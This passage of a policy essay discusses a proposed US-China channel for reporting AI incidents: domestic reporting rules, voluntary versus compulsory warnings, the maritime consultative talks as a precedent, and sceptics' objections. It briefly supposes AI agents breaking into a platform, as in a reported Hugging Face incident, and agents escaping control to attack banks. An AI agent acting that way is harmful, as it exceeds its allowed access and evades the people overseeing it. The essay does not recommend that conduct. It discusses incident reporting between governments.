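Suppose a Chinese company's agents broke into an American platform in the same way that Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, and nobody was hurt. One government might call this a serious loss of control and the other an ordinary commercial problem. If the Chinese contact point did send a warning, it would need enough detail for the Americans to find the agents. The Americans could then reply to confirm that the warning had reached someone able to act, and perhaps to report that the agents had also turned up elsewhere.

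Each government can pass on only what it knows, so domestic reporting rules matter. California's 15-day reports go to a state office rather than the federal government, though the new federal task force's reporting rule could fill that gap if it works. If the two governments promised to warn each other within a day, American officials could break the promise because no company had told them in time.

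Experts also disagree about whether reporting should be compulsory. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends a voluntary channel with no enforceable commitments, limited to technical information about shared risks such as malfunctions, theft and criminal misuse. 玉渊谭天 wants consequences for failing to report. A voluntary channel is much easier to start, because enforcing a penalty would mean proving that a government had hidden an incident, which would be very difficult without inspectors. But a government has the most reason to hide its most embarrassing failures, and those may be the ones its rival most needs to know about. A reasonable compromise might be to require each side only to acknowledge the messages it receives, since the sender can easily tell whether the other side has done so.

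Logogram proposes handling clearly hostile attacks by governments through other channels. This makes sense, but in the first hours of an incident nobody may know whether the cause is a government, a criminal or a badly supervised test. The first message should probably describe what is happening and leave blame for later.

### Lessons from older channels

Two engineers can look at the same misbehaving AI agent and disagree about whether anything serious has happened, whereas leaders did not need a definition to recognise a nuclear crisis. This makes it a little misleading to compare the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, as Berkowitz notes some people have done.

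A closer precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have met since 1998 to discuss safety at sea and in the air. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing AI dialogue that applies lessons from those meetings. They argue that the two countries can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in taking part. Logogram wants officials to use the channel for routine exchanges so that it still works in an emergency. In the full title of *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) also argue for a habit of talking.

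The maritime talks also show the limits of this approach. China cancelled them in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. The political dispute stopped the talks even though their subject was narrow and technical, and a misunderstood AI incident would be most dangerous during this kind of tension over Taiwan.

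### The sceptics' case

The most practical doubt is whether the right staff are involved. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up. Both countries have specialists in this work, but trade negotiators have led the talks. Although Bessent and He have the authority to get their governments to cooperate, neither runs an office that could judge at short notice whether a model's behaviour is dangerous. Because they also lead the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs or rare earths could stop both sets of talks.

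Abiri welcomes the channel as a good first step but points out that it is useful only after something has gone wrong. He thinks the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's exchange of testing practices would touch on that subject but would not impose any requirements on developers. Trump's resistance to regulation makes a joint requirement unlikely for now.

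A Chinese official deciding whether to report a dangerous failure would also have to consider that the United States might use the report to justify new restrictions. In the interview where he praised the military understanding, Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On the same day, two committee chairmen in the House of Representatives published their report, which drew on safety findings to argue against Chinese open-weight models.

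These doubts seem strong enough to make frequent, candid reports unlikely at first, but they are a weaker argument against having a channel at all. If AI agents escaped control and attacked banks in both countries, each government would benefit from exchanging information quickly, even if it distrusted the other. Without an existing channel, they would lose time setting one up during the attack.

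The September agreement at least shows that two governments can start talking without publishing much. The United States keeps its testing framework secret, China does not publish the results of its regulator's tests, and neither had to change this to reach an agreement. Privacy may even have helped, since neither side had to admit a weakness in public. But it makes the channel hard to judge from outside. If a year passes without news of an alert, nothing serious may have happened, or one government may have kept an incident to itself. The two governments could reduce that doubt at little risk by naming the offices responsible and announcing when they had exchanged a test message.
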